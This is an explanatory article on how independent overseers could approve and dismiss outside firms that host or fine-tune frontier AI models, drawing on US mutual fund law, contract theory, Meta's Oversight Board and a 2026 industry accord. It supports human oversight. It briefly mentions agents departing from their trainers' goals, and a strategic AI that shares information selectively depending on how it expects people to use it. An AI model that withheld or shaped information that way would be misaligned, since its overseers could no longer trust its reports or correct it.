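# Independent oversight of outside firms that operate or fine-tune frontier AI models

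## Outside firms that run or adapt frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most organisations that use one did not build it, and many do not run it either. A bank, hospital or ministry hires an outside firm to host the model, build software on it or train it further for a particular job, but remains responsible for the result. Independent oversight of such a firm means that somebody outside it has the right to approve certain steps before the firm takes them and to dismiss the firm quickly. US investment funds have long hired their managers on similar terms. It is less clear how well those terms suit a firm that delivers an AI agent whose behaviour comes from training.

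Outside firms already sell access to frontier models on a large scale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to the US company Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud services. Those sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

### Running a model and retraining it

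A frontier model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and the company that does the original training is called the developer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Hosting a model means keeping the weights on one's own machines and answering requests from customers, who don't need a copy. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on new examples or on graded attempts at a task, which changes some of the weights.

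An agent is a model with access to tools that let it act, for example by issuing a refund, editing a file or sending a message. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how models like Claude can produce responses that depart from the goals of the people who trained them, a danger that grows when an agent works with little or no supervision. Nobody wrote down the rules that such an agent follows, so people mostly learn how it behaves by testing it.

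An operator is an outside firm that hosts or runs a model, or agents built on it. It can change the model's standing instructions, the tools and accounts the model can use, the output filters, the logs, and which version is running. A fine-tuner changes the model's weights, which can shift its behaviour even on tasks that nobody had in mind during training. An operator's influence ends once someone else takes over running the model, but a fine-tuner's changes stay in the weights after it is dismissed. Undoing them takes an earlier copy of the weights or more training.

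Litigation over Claude in 2026 depended on something close to this distinction. The US Department of War (the Defense Department's present name) used a version of Claude for national-security customers through partner firms. After a dispute with Anthropic over two limits on use, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the declarations in separate courts. The California court found that a deployed model is static and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. It found that the company can change what the department runs only by training a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before use. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the other case, Anthropic likewise argued that it can influence the department's models only before deployment.

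In September the federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless upheld one of the declarations by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Anthropic has challenged the ruling. The two courts agree more on the technology than on the law. A company with no access to a running model may still have shaped how it behaves, and a fine-tuner is in that position once it has delivered its work.

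### The kinds of firm at work in late 2026

Who can alter, copy or switch off the model depends on the kind of firm, and often on several firms at once.

| Kind of firm | Who can alter the weights | Who holds a copy | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | The developer, by delivering a new model | The host | The host; a customer can only stop using it |
| Government integrator | The developer, by delivering a new model for the government to test | The host, the contractor or the agency | Each of them, for the part it runs; not the developer |
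| Fine-tuning service | The service, on the customer's orders | The service, within the customer's account | The service or the customer |
| Agent builder | The developer | The developer or a host | The developer or host; the builder can stop its own agents |
| Test-environment vendor | Usually the developer | Usually the developer or a host | The vendor can stop the test, but not the model |

AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, hosts other developers' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* says that Bedrock has a separate account for each developer in every region where the service is available. AWS owns and operates these accounts, and makes a deep copy of the developer's software into them after delivery. The developer has no access to the accounts, so it can't see the logs or customers' prompts. A host can physically possess a model without having broad legal rights to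 it. According to Mondaq's *Where Dependence Sits*, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including the right to build the models into its own products, whereas Amazon mostly just distributes Claude. An appointing body (the organisation that hires the outside firm) therefore needs to know both whose machines hold the weights and what its host's licence permits.

The machines may even be in the customer's own building. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, describes an arrangement in which the customer supplies the site, power and network, AWS installs and runs everything, and neither AWS nor Anthropic can read the customer's data. The Turkish bank Akbank is an early user. The customer can presumably cut the power, but it would depend on AWS to keep the model running.

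Government integrators add a layer on top of the host. Before the dispute, Pentagon staff reached Claude through interfaces designed by the data company Palantir, while the model itself was hosted in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. Each answer therefore depended on three companies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on use were purely contractual, and that the company could not enforce them technically or directly see what the department did. The government could block access itself. When the president ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using Claude, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, which stop staff from reaching a model but leave every copy of the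 weights in place.

AWS also sells fine-tuning as a hosted service through Bedrock. A customer can encrypt its customised model with a key it manages, and AWS then receives a grant to use that key. If Bedrock can read the model only through that grant, the customer should be able to lock AWS out by withdrawing it. According to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026), the new model is by default available only in the account and region where the customer created it, though the customer can copy some types to other regions. The customer chooses the training examples and AWS supplies the training infrastructure. A consultancy that also picks the examples and decides what counts as a good answer has far more influence over the result than AWS does, and is the more important case for oversight.

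Other firms build agents on another company's model. AWS offers a service for doing this with Claude, now in preview. Bedrock starts the agent and stores its memory and session history, while the agent's tools and the code it runs stay in the customer's account, under permissions the customer sets (Computertrends, *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků*, in Czech). A similar service pairs OpenAI's models with AWS's infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*.

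Smaller builders have much less leverage over the developer. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, they buy access on standard terms and tell their customers that they cannot predict when the developer will retune, restrict or retire the model. In its example, an agent reads a complaint, checks the account, picks a response and issues a credit. If the developer retunes the model, the service stays up but the agent may decide credits differently. This unpredictability is not a general excuse, according to the commentary, because the builder still controls how it protects customers' data, what its agents may do and what records they leave, and a contract can deal with model changes through notice and testing.

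Vendors of test environments build and run simulated offices, websites or computer networks in which others train or test an agent. These vendors usually don't need a copy of the model's weights, since they can reach the model over a network. They decide what the simulation connects to, which matters because a test with a live internet connection can affect real systems.

### Four roles

The developer trained the base model. The appointing body hires the outside firm and is accountable for what the system does. The outside firm operates the model, fine-tunes it, or does both. The overseer is a person or body, independent of the outside firm, that holds rights over the firm's contract. One company can fill more than one role, as AWS does when it both hosts a model and runs the fine-tuning.

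An overseer is easily confused with an auditor, an evaluator or a regulator. An auditor checks records against a standard and gives an opinion. An evaluator tests the model and reports how it behaved. Neither can stop anything unless someone with authority acts on the findings. A regulator can, but its power comes from statute and covers every firm in its field, whereas an overseer's power comes from a contract and covers only the firm that signed it. At the Department of War, cloud companies and the department tested each new Claude model, and the department approved it for use. The secretary later relied on statute to exclude Anthropic. An overseer would have held the power to approve models separately from the officials who wanted the system running.

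The case for creating such an overseer rests on six premises. The overseer is independent of the firm. The firm needs the overseer's approval for important changes, and the overseer can see enough to judge them. The overseer can end the contract at short notice without proving a breach, and it can stop the agent even sooner. Finally, the appointing body can recover what it needs to continue without the firm.

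In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) considers the case for giving developers the last word because they know their models best, and argues for dividing authority instead. Developers should decide whether a dangerous capability goes on the market at all, and the organisation using an agent should decide what the agent may do there, because that organisation bears the consequences. Existing frameworks take a similar approach. Under the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, while the organisations using those systems must assign that oversight, monitor the system and keep logs. The voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is based on each organisation's own tolerance for risk.

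Wang's comparison is qualitative, and Wang uses it to argue for a particular control scheme, so it is weak evidence about what works in practice. It also focuses on two parties. An outside firm working between the developer and the appointing body will often know less about the base model than the developer and bear less of the harm than the appointing body, while making most of the daily decisions.

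### Why the contract leaves gaps

The appointing body could try to manage all this by writing down exactly what the firm and its agent must do. Economists call the ideal version a complete contingent contract, which fixes what each party owes in every possible situation. They have long held that such a contract is routinely impossible to write, so real contracts are incomplete. People cannot foresee every situation, drafting costs money, and no court could verify some of the facts that matter.

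Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the idea of incomplete contracts to AI. In their example, a robot earns reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase. Law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract, so she expects to pay for breakages, lose her job or at least feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers cannot avoid misspecified rewards and that AI systems will need some way to draw on outside norms, as the worker does.

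The vase example is somewhat dated, since a current language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and would very likely steer around the vase. It may still misjudge a less familiar case. An appointing body that hires a firm to fine-tune a model has to worry about gaps in both the contract and the model's training. A court can fill gaps in the contract after a dispute, but that doesn't correct the model's next action.

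Adding more targets to the contract would not necessarily help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to a result from the economics of incentives that strong rewards for easily measured tasks draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores teach to the test. A fine-tuner paid by the number of complaints its agent closes has a similar reason to neglect whether they were closed fairly. The alternative is to leave the contract incomplete on purpose and name someone to decide the open questions later, when more is known. Economists usually have a judge or arbitrator in mind for this role, but an overseer would make these decisions while the work is still going on.

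### Authority on paper and in practice

Someone with the right to make a decision may not control it in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority." Its example is a thesis jury whose outside members get involved only once the document is finished, when they have little time to investigate and usually have to accept it.

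In their model an agent (here, the outside firm) looks for a good project and proposes it to a principal, who can overrule him. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and the agent does so with probability $e$. If the principal knows, she picks her own favourite, worth $B$ to her. If only the agent knows, he proposes his favourite, which is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. With $g_P(E)$ as her cost of finding out, her expected payoff is

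$$U_P = E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E).$$

With the made-up values $B = 100$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $e = 0.8$, a principal who knows nothing approves whatever the agent proposes and can expect 40. One who is informed half the time can expect 70, not counting the effort of informing herself. But the agent gets his preferred option only when the principal is uninformed, so his gain from extra effort is proportional to $1-E$, and he searches less as she learns more. If $e$ drops to 0.6, her expected payoff falls from 70 to 65. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a similar effect could arise with a sufficiently strategic AI system, which might share information depending on how it expects people to use it.

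The model fits an overseer imperfectly. An overseer with an approval right can refuse a proposal but cannot substitute its own, so good information is worth somewhat less to it than to the principal in the model. The rubber-stamping result also assumes that the agent's proposals are worth accepting on average. If a bad proposal could do severe harm, an overseer who cannot tell good proposals from bad may do better to refuse them all, in which case the appointing body is paying for an agent it cannot use.

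## How investment funds hire and dismiss an outside adviser

A US mutual fund is a pool of stocks, bonds and similar assets that belongs to the people who buy shares in it. An outside firm, the adviser, manages the pool under contract. Since 1940, federal law has let the fund's board of directors and its shareholders approve that contract and end it without proving a breach. Fund law is therefore a long-running example of the formal authority that an overseer of an AI firm would hold. More than 125 million Americans invest in funds with such boards, according to *Recognizing the Important Role of Fund Boards* (Pan, 2026), an article from the industry's trade association.

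### A company with no staff

A mutual fund usually has no employees. In *Jones v. Harris Assocs* (2010), the Supreme Court described the typical arrangement, in which an adviser creates the fund, selects its directors and manages its investments. According to Morley's *The Separation of Funds and Managers* (2014), the adviser first sets up the fund as a separate legal entity and then has it sign a contract with the adviser. The adviser can do this by writing the contract into the fund's founding documents, or by holding all the initial shares and voting them in favour. It sells shares to the public only after the contract is in place.

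The contract gives the adviser sole authority over the investments and requires it to supply everything else the fund needs, from accountants to office space. The fund is in effect a shell that owns the assets while the adviser does all the work. The largest advisers run thousands of these funds, often under one brand name.

An investment fund's adviser creates the fund that becomes its client. An organisation that hires an AI firm, such as a bank or ministry, starts from a better position because it existed before the firm did any work for it and chose the firm itself.

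The clearest conflict is over fees. In its rule *Disclosure Regarding Approval of Investment Advisory Contracts by Directors of Investment Companies* (2004), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US funds, notes that fund shareholders ordinarily want low fees while the adviser's own shareholders often want high ones. If a $1 billion fund raises its annual fee from 0.8% to 0.9%, another $1 million a year moves from the fund's shareholders to the adviser's. Nobody would object to the increase if the adviser spoke for both groups. An adviser with many funds also decides which of them gets a scarce investment opportunity or its best staff. In the opening section of the Investment Company Act of 1940, Congress included funds run in the interest of their advisers instead of their shareholders among the harms the Act is meant to reduce.

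### What section 15 requires

The Act relies heavily on the board to control this conflict. The Supreme Court called the independence of fund directors the "cornerstone" of that effort in a 2010 opinion (FindLaw copy). Section 15 puts that independence into practice by giving directors specific powers over the adviser's contract.

Under section 15(a), nobody may act as a fund's adviser without a written contract approved by a majority of the fund's voting shares. The contract must precisely describe all the pay the adviser will receive. The Act defines a majority as either more than half of all the voting shares or 67% of the shares present at a meeting where more than half are present, whichever is less. In a fund with 1 million shares, if the holders of 600,000 attend or send proxies, 402,000 votes are enough.

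The contract can run for two years on that approval. After that, it lapses unless the board or the shareholders specifically approve it at least once a year. A board that has lost confidence in the adviser therefore doesn't need to make a case for dismissing it.

The contract must also allow the board, or holders of a majority of the shares, to end it at any time, without penalty, on no more than 60 days' written notice. This is termination without cause, meaning the fund doesn't have to show that the adviser broke the contract. The parties can agree on a shorter notice period, such as a week. The adviser's own right to end the contract depends on its other terms.

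Finally, the contract must end automatically if the adviser assigns it. The Act's definition of assignment includes the sale of a controlling block of the adviser's own shares, and it presumes that anyone with more than 25% of the votes has control. If the founder of an advisory firm sells a 40% stake, the firm's fund contracts will normally end, even if its staff stay the same. Each fund then decides whether to rehire the firm under its new owner. An appointing body might want the same protection if one of its competitors bought the company that fine-tunes its model.

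Much of the price of an advisory firm presumably reflects the buyer's expectation that the funds will sign again. Section 15(f) lets the sellers keep their profit only if at least 75% of the fund's directors are independent of both the old and the new adviser for three years, and the sale does not place an unfair burden on the fund. When the directors evaluate a contract, they may not consider what the buyer paid for the firm.

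Section 15(c) also requires a majority of the independent directors to approve the contract and each renewal, whatever the shareholders or the full board decide. They must vote in person, at a meeting called for that purpose. Without their approval, the fund may not enter into, renew or perform the contract.

The same subsection requires directors to request and evaluate whatever information they reasonably need to judge the contract's terms, and requires the adviser to supply it. An adviser that withholds relevant figures is therefore breaking the law, whatever its contract says about confidentiality. Fund directors call this yearly review the "15(c) process", according to *Advisory Contract Approval*, a guide from the Independent Directors Council.

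### Why Congress strengthened the vote

The duty to supply information dates only from 1970. Knickle (2011), in *The Mutual Fund's Section 15(c) Process*, traces it to a 1966 SEC report that examined why competition did so little to hold down advisers' fees. The SEC found that independent directors relied on the adviser's own staff for guidance, lacked time, pay and information, and could not in practice end the contract or even threaten to. The power to dismiss had been in the Act since 1940, but it had evidently given directors little real authority.

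Congress responded in 1970 by removing the option of a shareholder vote in place of the independent directors' vote. It also required directors to vote in person, and replaced the test of who was "affiliated" with the adviser by a broader test of who was "interested". Finally, it gave advisers a fiduciary duty (a legal duty of loyalty) over their fees, and shareholders can enforce that duty in court.

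In such a lawsuit, Knickle explains, an adviser is liable only if its fee is so large that it bears no reasonable relationship to the services and could not have come from arm's-length bargaining. An adviser can charge a fee that is poor value without being liable, so limiting fees depends mostly on the yearly vote.

In 2004 the SEC required funds to publish their boards' reasons for approving each adviser's contract. A fund must explain what its board concluded about the quality of the adviser's services, the adviser's investment performance, costs and profits, whether costs per dollar should fall as the fund grows, and whether the fee passes those savings on to investors. A companion rule made funds keep the written materials that directors had considered, so that SEC examiners could check whether the directors had enough information.

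Two commenters objected to the SEC's description of renewing an adviser's contract as selecting the adviser. They argued that investors had already chosen the adviser by buying the fund, and that directors should override that choice only in the most egregious cases. The SEC replied that it did not expect boards to replace advisers routinely, but that a decision to renew is in effect a decision to select. The same dispute would arise with AI, because a hospital board that has approved an operator may regard the yearly review as a formality, even though the review is meant to be a new decision to appoint.

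### A vote of three to two that fails

For example, a fund's board might have five directors, three of whom are independent and two of whom work for the adviser. If all five attend and nobody abstains, the double vote means that renewing the adviser's contract requires at least three votes, including at least two from the independent directors.

| Motion | Votes in favour | Full board | Independent directors | Result |
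|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | Ana, Dev, Ed | 3 to 2 | 1 to 2 | Fails |
| Renew | Ana, Ben, Dev | 3 to 2 | 2 to 1 | Passes |
| Renew | Ana, Ben | 2 to 3 | 2 to 1 | Fails, unless shareholders approve renewal |
| Terminate | Ana, Ben | 2 to 3 | No separate vote | Fails |
| Terminate | Ana, Ben, Carla | 3 to 2 | No separate vote | Passes |

In the top row, the adviser's two employees need only one other director's vote for a board majority, but the contract still fails. Shareholder approval would not be enough either, because the independent directors must also approve the contract.

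Ending the contract partway through the year is harder than refusing to renew it. Section 15 lets the full board or the shareholders terminate the contract, but gives the independent directors no separate vote. Ben and Carla can block a renewal on their own, but they need a third vote to dismiss the adviser mid-term. If Ana sides with the adviser, they have to wait for the renewal date.

The gap between independent directors' power to block a renewal and their power to end a contract early is wider on a board with fewer of them. Section 10 of the Act, in FindLaw's text, allows up to 60% of a board to be interested persons, so a board of five may have just two independent directors. Renewal needs a majority of the independent directors, so either of the two could block it, but even together they could not end the contract early. In practice, according to Pan, independent directors hold most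 of the seats on most fund boards. An AI contract based on this design could close the gap by letting the overseers end the contract on their own.

### Who counts as independent

The Act decides who is independent by listing the ties that disqualify a person. A director with any of them is an "interested person". Under the definitions in the U.S. Code, the ties to an adviser include:

- working for it, sitting on its board, or holding 5% or more of its voting shares
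- being a close relative of someone who does, including by marriage or adoption
- knowingly having any financial interest in securities of the adviser or of a company that controls it, however small
- having acted as its lawyer since the start of the fund's last two completed financial years
- having traded for or lent money to the adviser's funds in the past six months

The SEC can also disqualify someone by order if it finds a material business or professional relationship within the same two-year window. Owning shares in the fund or sitting on its board doesn't disqualify a director, but owning a single share in the adviser's parent company does. A large investment in the fund is probably helpful, since it gives the director a reason to want low fees.

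Most of these ties are easy to check from records. The list leaves out friendship and having been picked for the board by the adviser. Critics have long doubted that directors who pass the test always act independently.

### Holding the assets and replacing the adviser

A right to dismiss the adviser would be of little use if the adviser could keep the fund's money. Section 17(f), also in the U.S. Code, requires a fund to place its securities with a custodian, which may be a bank or a member firm of a national stock exchange. A fund may hold them itself only under the conditions in the eCFR's *Custody of investments by registered management investment company*. The adviser decides what to buy and sell, but the custodian holds the securities and can take instructions from someone else when the adviser's contract ends.

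Morley describes custodians as independent of both the fund and the manager, though the Act allows the SEC to set conditions under which a bank affiliated with the fund may serve. The fund's separate legal identity also protects it. When Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, their creditors could not seize the assets of funds the two companies managed, apart from any shares the companies owned in those funds. Model weights are harder to protect this way, because a firm can return one copy and keep another.

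The board can end the old adviser's contract by itself, but a new contract needs a shareholder vote, and a fund without employees cannot manage its own investments while it organises the vote. The SEC adopted rule 15a-4 in 1980 to cover this period. The rule let an adviser serve for up to 120 days under an "interim contract" that shareholders had not yet approved (SEC, 1998). The SEC later extended the limit to 150 days (SEC, 1999).

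The current terms are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary exemption for certain investment advisers* (2022). The 150 days run from the end of the old contract, so if the board gives the full 60 days' notice, the fund has up to 210 days from the notice to find a permanent replacement and win the shareholders' approval. The interim adviser may not earn more than the old contract would have paid. The board, including a majority of its independent directors, must approve the interim contract within 10 business days of the termination, and may meet by telephone to do so.

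Stricter terms apply when the old contract ended because the adviser's owners sold the firm at a profit. The directors must then approve the interim contract in person before the old one ends, and find that the service will be at least as good. The fund can end the interim contract on 10 days' notice instead of 60. A third party holds the adviser's fees in escrow until the shareholders vote. The adviser receives the full balance if the shareholders approve it, and otherwise receives its costs or the balance, whichever is less. With $2 million in the account and costs of $1.5 million, a rejected adviser would recover the $1.5 million with interest but make no profit.

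An appointing body could use both versions. A standby operator on capped fees would keep a service running after a dismissal, and escrow would stop a newly acquired firm from profiting before anyone had approved its new owner.

### Why investors accept so little control

Fund shareholders own no part of the adviser and have little say in how it works. Critics, including Vanguard founder John Bogle, have argued that this separation harms shareholders. Morley argues that it mostly benefits them, because it protects their money from the adviser's debts and business risks and lets one firm spread its costs over many funds. Morley also argues that shareholders don't need control because the right to leave the fund serves them better.

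A mutual fund must buy back its shares on request. The law allows it seven days, but almost all funds do it daily. The price is the shareholder's portion of the fund's assets minus its debts, valued that day, with no deduction for the adviser's future fees. If that portion is $100 a share and the adviser announces that it will charge an extra $1 a share every year from tomorrow, an investor can still leave today with the full $100. If an ordinary company announced the same increase in its yearly costs, its share price would fall at once, by about $10 if investors discount future money at 10% a year. Its shareholders could sell only at the lower price, so they would have a reason to stay and fight the increase, whereas the fund investor can avoid it by moving to another fund.

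As evidence, Morley compares several kinds of fund. Mutual funds are the easiest to leave, and Morley knows of no case in which their shareholders contested a director election. Hedge funds let investors leave monthly or quarterly, and their contracts usually let investors dismiss the manager only for egregious misconduct. Private equity funds hold investors' money for five to ten years, and their investors get more detailed contracts and sometimes a veto over conflicts of interest. Closed-end funds don't buy back shares, and their shares tend to trade below the value of the underlying assets.

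The pattern fits the theory but isn't a controlled test of it. Morley relies largely on model contracts and conversations with practitioners. Private equity is also harder for the theory to explain, because its investors can't easily leave or dismiss the manager. Morley argues that performance pay, often around 20% of a fund's gains, partly makes up for this. He acknowledges that the theory also applies less well to investors who lack the time or knowledge to notice a bad fund.

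On this account, section 15 matters least in mutual funds, which hold most of the money. Morley calls shareholder votes in these funds a useless and expensive formality. An organisation that has built its work around an outside firm's agent has no share to cash in at a fair price. It can leave only by ending the contract and rebuilding whatever depended on the agent. The people the agent deals with, such as patients or benefit claimants, may not be able to leave at all. Both are much closer to investors in a closed-end fund, who Morley thinks need stronger protection. Boards of closed-end funds dismiss advisers more often than boards of mutual funds do, but far less often than ordinary companies dismiss their managers, because replacing an adviser means setting up the fund's whole administration again.

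### The argument in six premises

The case for applying this design to AI starts from the interest an operator or fine-tuner has in keeping its contract. If overseers who don't depend on the firm can refuse its proposals and easily dismiss it, the firm will do better by serving the body that appointed it than by cutting corners. Where that incentive fails, the overseers can still stop the work and give it to someone else. Fund law has at least a partial counterpart to each of the argument's six premises.

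1. Overseers judge independently. They have nothing to gain from the firm's success and are willing to refuse it. Fund law tries to secure this with the interested-person test and the separate vote.
2. Approval reaches the decisions that matter. Fund directors approve the adviser's contract and fees, and leave individual trades to the adviser.
3. Overseers can see what they approve. They receive enough information, early enough, to tell a good proposal from a bad one. Section 15(c) obliges directors to ask for it and advisers to supply it.
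4. Overseers can end the contract quickly and cheaply. In a fund the notice period is at most 60 days, there is no penalty, and an interim adviser can fill the gap.
5. A stop comes before the harm. Someone can halt the work before a bad decision does serious damage. Section 15 has no provision for suspending an adviser, though mutual fund investors can withdraw their own money while the notice period runs.
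6. Ending the contract returns control of the asset. The dismissed firm can no longer use it. In a fund, the custodian already holds the securities when the adviser leaves.

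## What makes an overseer independent

An overseer who depends on the firm may approve whatever it proposes, so the argument's first premise is that overseers judge independently. Fund law tests for this by listing the financial, family and professional ties that disqualify a director. A director can pass that test and still have good reasons not to upset the adviser, for example if the adviser chose her for a well-paid seat. Five broader questions catch more of these reasons:

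1. Who appoints the overseer? A firm that makes the choice can pick someone agreeable and never need to ask for a favour.
2. Who pays? An overseer that lives on the firm's money has an interest in keeping the firm content.
3. Who can dismiss the overseer, and on what grounds? Protection matters most in the weeks after a refusal.
4. What other business does the overseer have with the firm? A consultancy that earns $1 million a year from overseeing a firm and $20 million from selling the firm's products will think about the $20 million.
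5. Can the contracting parties delete the role? The appointing body and the firm wrote the contract, and two parties who agree can normally rewrite it.

An overseer should be independent of the body that appoints it as well as of the firm. If a hospital's chief executive has promised savings from an AI agent and can dismiss the overseer, the overseer may find it as hard to refuse a new version of the agent as it would if the operator had that power.

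Good answers to all five questions don't guarantee that an overseer will act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. FINMA had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had raised concerns about it for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Fund boards as outsourced regulators

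US mutual funds have relied on independent overseers since 1940, and Palmiter (2006) argues in *The Mutual Fund Board* that the experiment failed. Congress had found that boards in the 1920s did little to restrain advisers, and he finds it odd that it responded by giving boards more to do. Directors became outsourced regulators, but the firm they regulated still chose and paid them.

The adviser picks a fund's first directors and vets later candidates. After the first election, shareholders need to vote again only when too few of the sitting directors were elected by shareholders, so funds do not hold annual elections. Palmiter, like Morley, found no election in which anyone ran against the adviser's candidates.

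Directors of large fund groups earn a lot for part-time work. T. Rowe Price raised the pay of its funds' independent directors from $150,000 to $190,000 a year for 2005. Suppose a director expects to serve another eight years at that rate, and believes taking a hard line on fees would raise her chance of losing the seat by 10 percentage points. Her expected loss is 0.1 × 8 × $190,000, or $152,000, even if nobody threatens her.

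Boards also have no staff to advise them on investment policy and cannot realistically hire another adviser. Palmiter's example is a 2005 negotiation at AIM, a fund group with $64 billion under management and annual revenues of $742 million. The managers offered to cut fees by $17 million. The independent directors asked for another $3 million, and the managers agreed. The extra cut saved an investor with $10,000 in the funds about 47 cents a year. A defender of fund boards could cite the same episode, because the directors got the cut they asked for.

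The conduct of fund boards in the scandals of 2003 is harder to defend. Some fund groups had let favoured clients trade rapidly in and out of their funds at the expense of long-term investors. The boards did little to find or fix the problem, and New York's attorney general, followed by the SEC, exposed most of it. The SEC then required advisers to appoint a compliance officer with direct access to the board. Palmiter takes this as an implicit admission that the SEC doubted the boards. He also complains that nobody watched the directors, because the SEC, the federal courts and the state courts each deferred to them, hoping someone else would keep watch.

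Palmiter's main evidence is that fund expenses grew as a share of assets while the industry expanded, even though a larger fund should cost less per dollar to run. But average fees have fallen a long way since 2006, largely because investors moved into cheap index funds, which suggests that competition did more than boards to lower them. The evidence also can't show which of the boards' weaknesses let expenses rise. Directors owed their seats to the adviser, but they also lacked good information and a credible replacement for the adviser, and a truly independent board with the same problems might have done no better.

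Roiter (2016), in *Disentangling Mutual Fund Governance from Corporate Governance*, thinks regulators have been asking mutual fund boards to do the wrong job. An ordinary company can drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but fund directors can't bargain that way with the fund's adviser, and generally don't think they can, because the adviser created the fund and investors chose the adviser when they bought the shares. Roiter would have directors check that the adviser obeys the law and doesn't put its own interests first. Investors can discipline the adviser themselves by redeeming their shares, which reduces its income.

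This is a more modest job, and part-time outsiders could plausibly do it well. An AI overseer with a similar job might check a firm's work against conditions set in advance and leave the choice of the best model or price to the appointing body. But Roiter, like Morley, relies on investors' freedom to leave. An appointing body cannot leave as easily, so its overseer probably needs stronger powers than Roiter would give a fund board. He also proposes funds that investors would organise themselves, with an advisory contract that could move periodically from one adviser to another, which is closer to the appointing body's position.

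Courts have mostly defended boards by looking at how they reach decisions. In *Jones v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that if independent directors had the relevant facts and followed a careful process, a judge should give considerable weight to the fee they approved, even if the judge would have weighed the facts differently. If the process was poor, or the adviser withheld important information, the judge must examine the fee more closely. This rule gives advisers a reason to keep directors informed, but it doesn't answer Palmiter's complaint about selection, because directors who owe their seats to the adviser can follow a careful process and still be reluctant to refuse.

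An appointing body can avoid the worst of this problem by choosing the overseers itself and paying them from its own budget. It would have to turn down a ready-made oversight panel offered as part of the operator's service, even if accepting one would be convenient.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta launched its Oversight Board in 2019 to review whether particular posts should stay on its platforms. Two of the board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), say in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it has issued more than 200 decisions, which bind Meta to leave posts up or take them down. The board has also made more than 300 nonbinding recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of them in whole or in part.

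Yoshino and Lemos propose that AI companies set up similar bodies that control their own membership and have money the company cannot take back. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for cause. Staggering slows any attempt to take over the body. If three of nine seats came up each year, a company that gained control of appointments could not replace a majority until the second year.

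A fund board can end its adviser's contract without proving a breach. An AI contract needs to give the overseer the same power over the firm, and also to prevent anyone from removing the overseer without proving misconduct. An overseer who could lose her seat as easily as the firm could lose its contract would be in a weak position to threaten the firm.

Irrevocable funding, which a company cannot take back, can still run out, and the company then decides whether to give more. An overseer whose money is running low has some reason to please the company. Funding that renews under a formula would be safer than a single large gift.

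The board also takes some of its standards from international human rights law, which Meta cannot amend when a ruling becomes inconvenient. An overseer of a fine-tuned agent has no equivalent law to draw on for most decisions, but the appointing body could write down its criteria before the firm delivers anything and publish any later change.

Yoshino and Lemos apply their test to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board. They call it innovative but object that its governing agreement is not public, that its trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders can override it through powers that outsiders hardly understand. A trustee who makes an unpopular decision must be reappointed within a year to keep her seat.

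Yoshino and Lemos are members of Meta's Oversight Board, so they have an interest in its reputation, though they call it a work in progress. The board's binding decisions also have fairly low stakes, since restoring one post costs Meta little. An order to withdraw a fine-tuned model from ten hospitals would cost an operator far more, so the board's record is weak evidence that a company would obey such an order.

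### Auditors for the frontier developers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits each company to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

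The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. According to National Law Review, it sets no standard for an auditor's independence or qualifications and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The companies can therefore choose, pay and replace their own auditors. The board committee belongs to the company under review, and its members normally owe their duties to that company, though the committee may be independent of management.

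The signatories have since agreed on dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and would "aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

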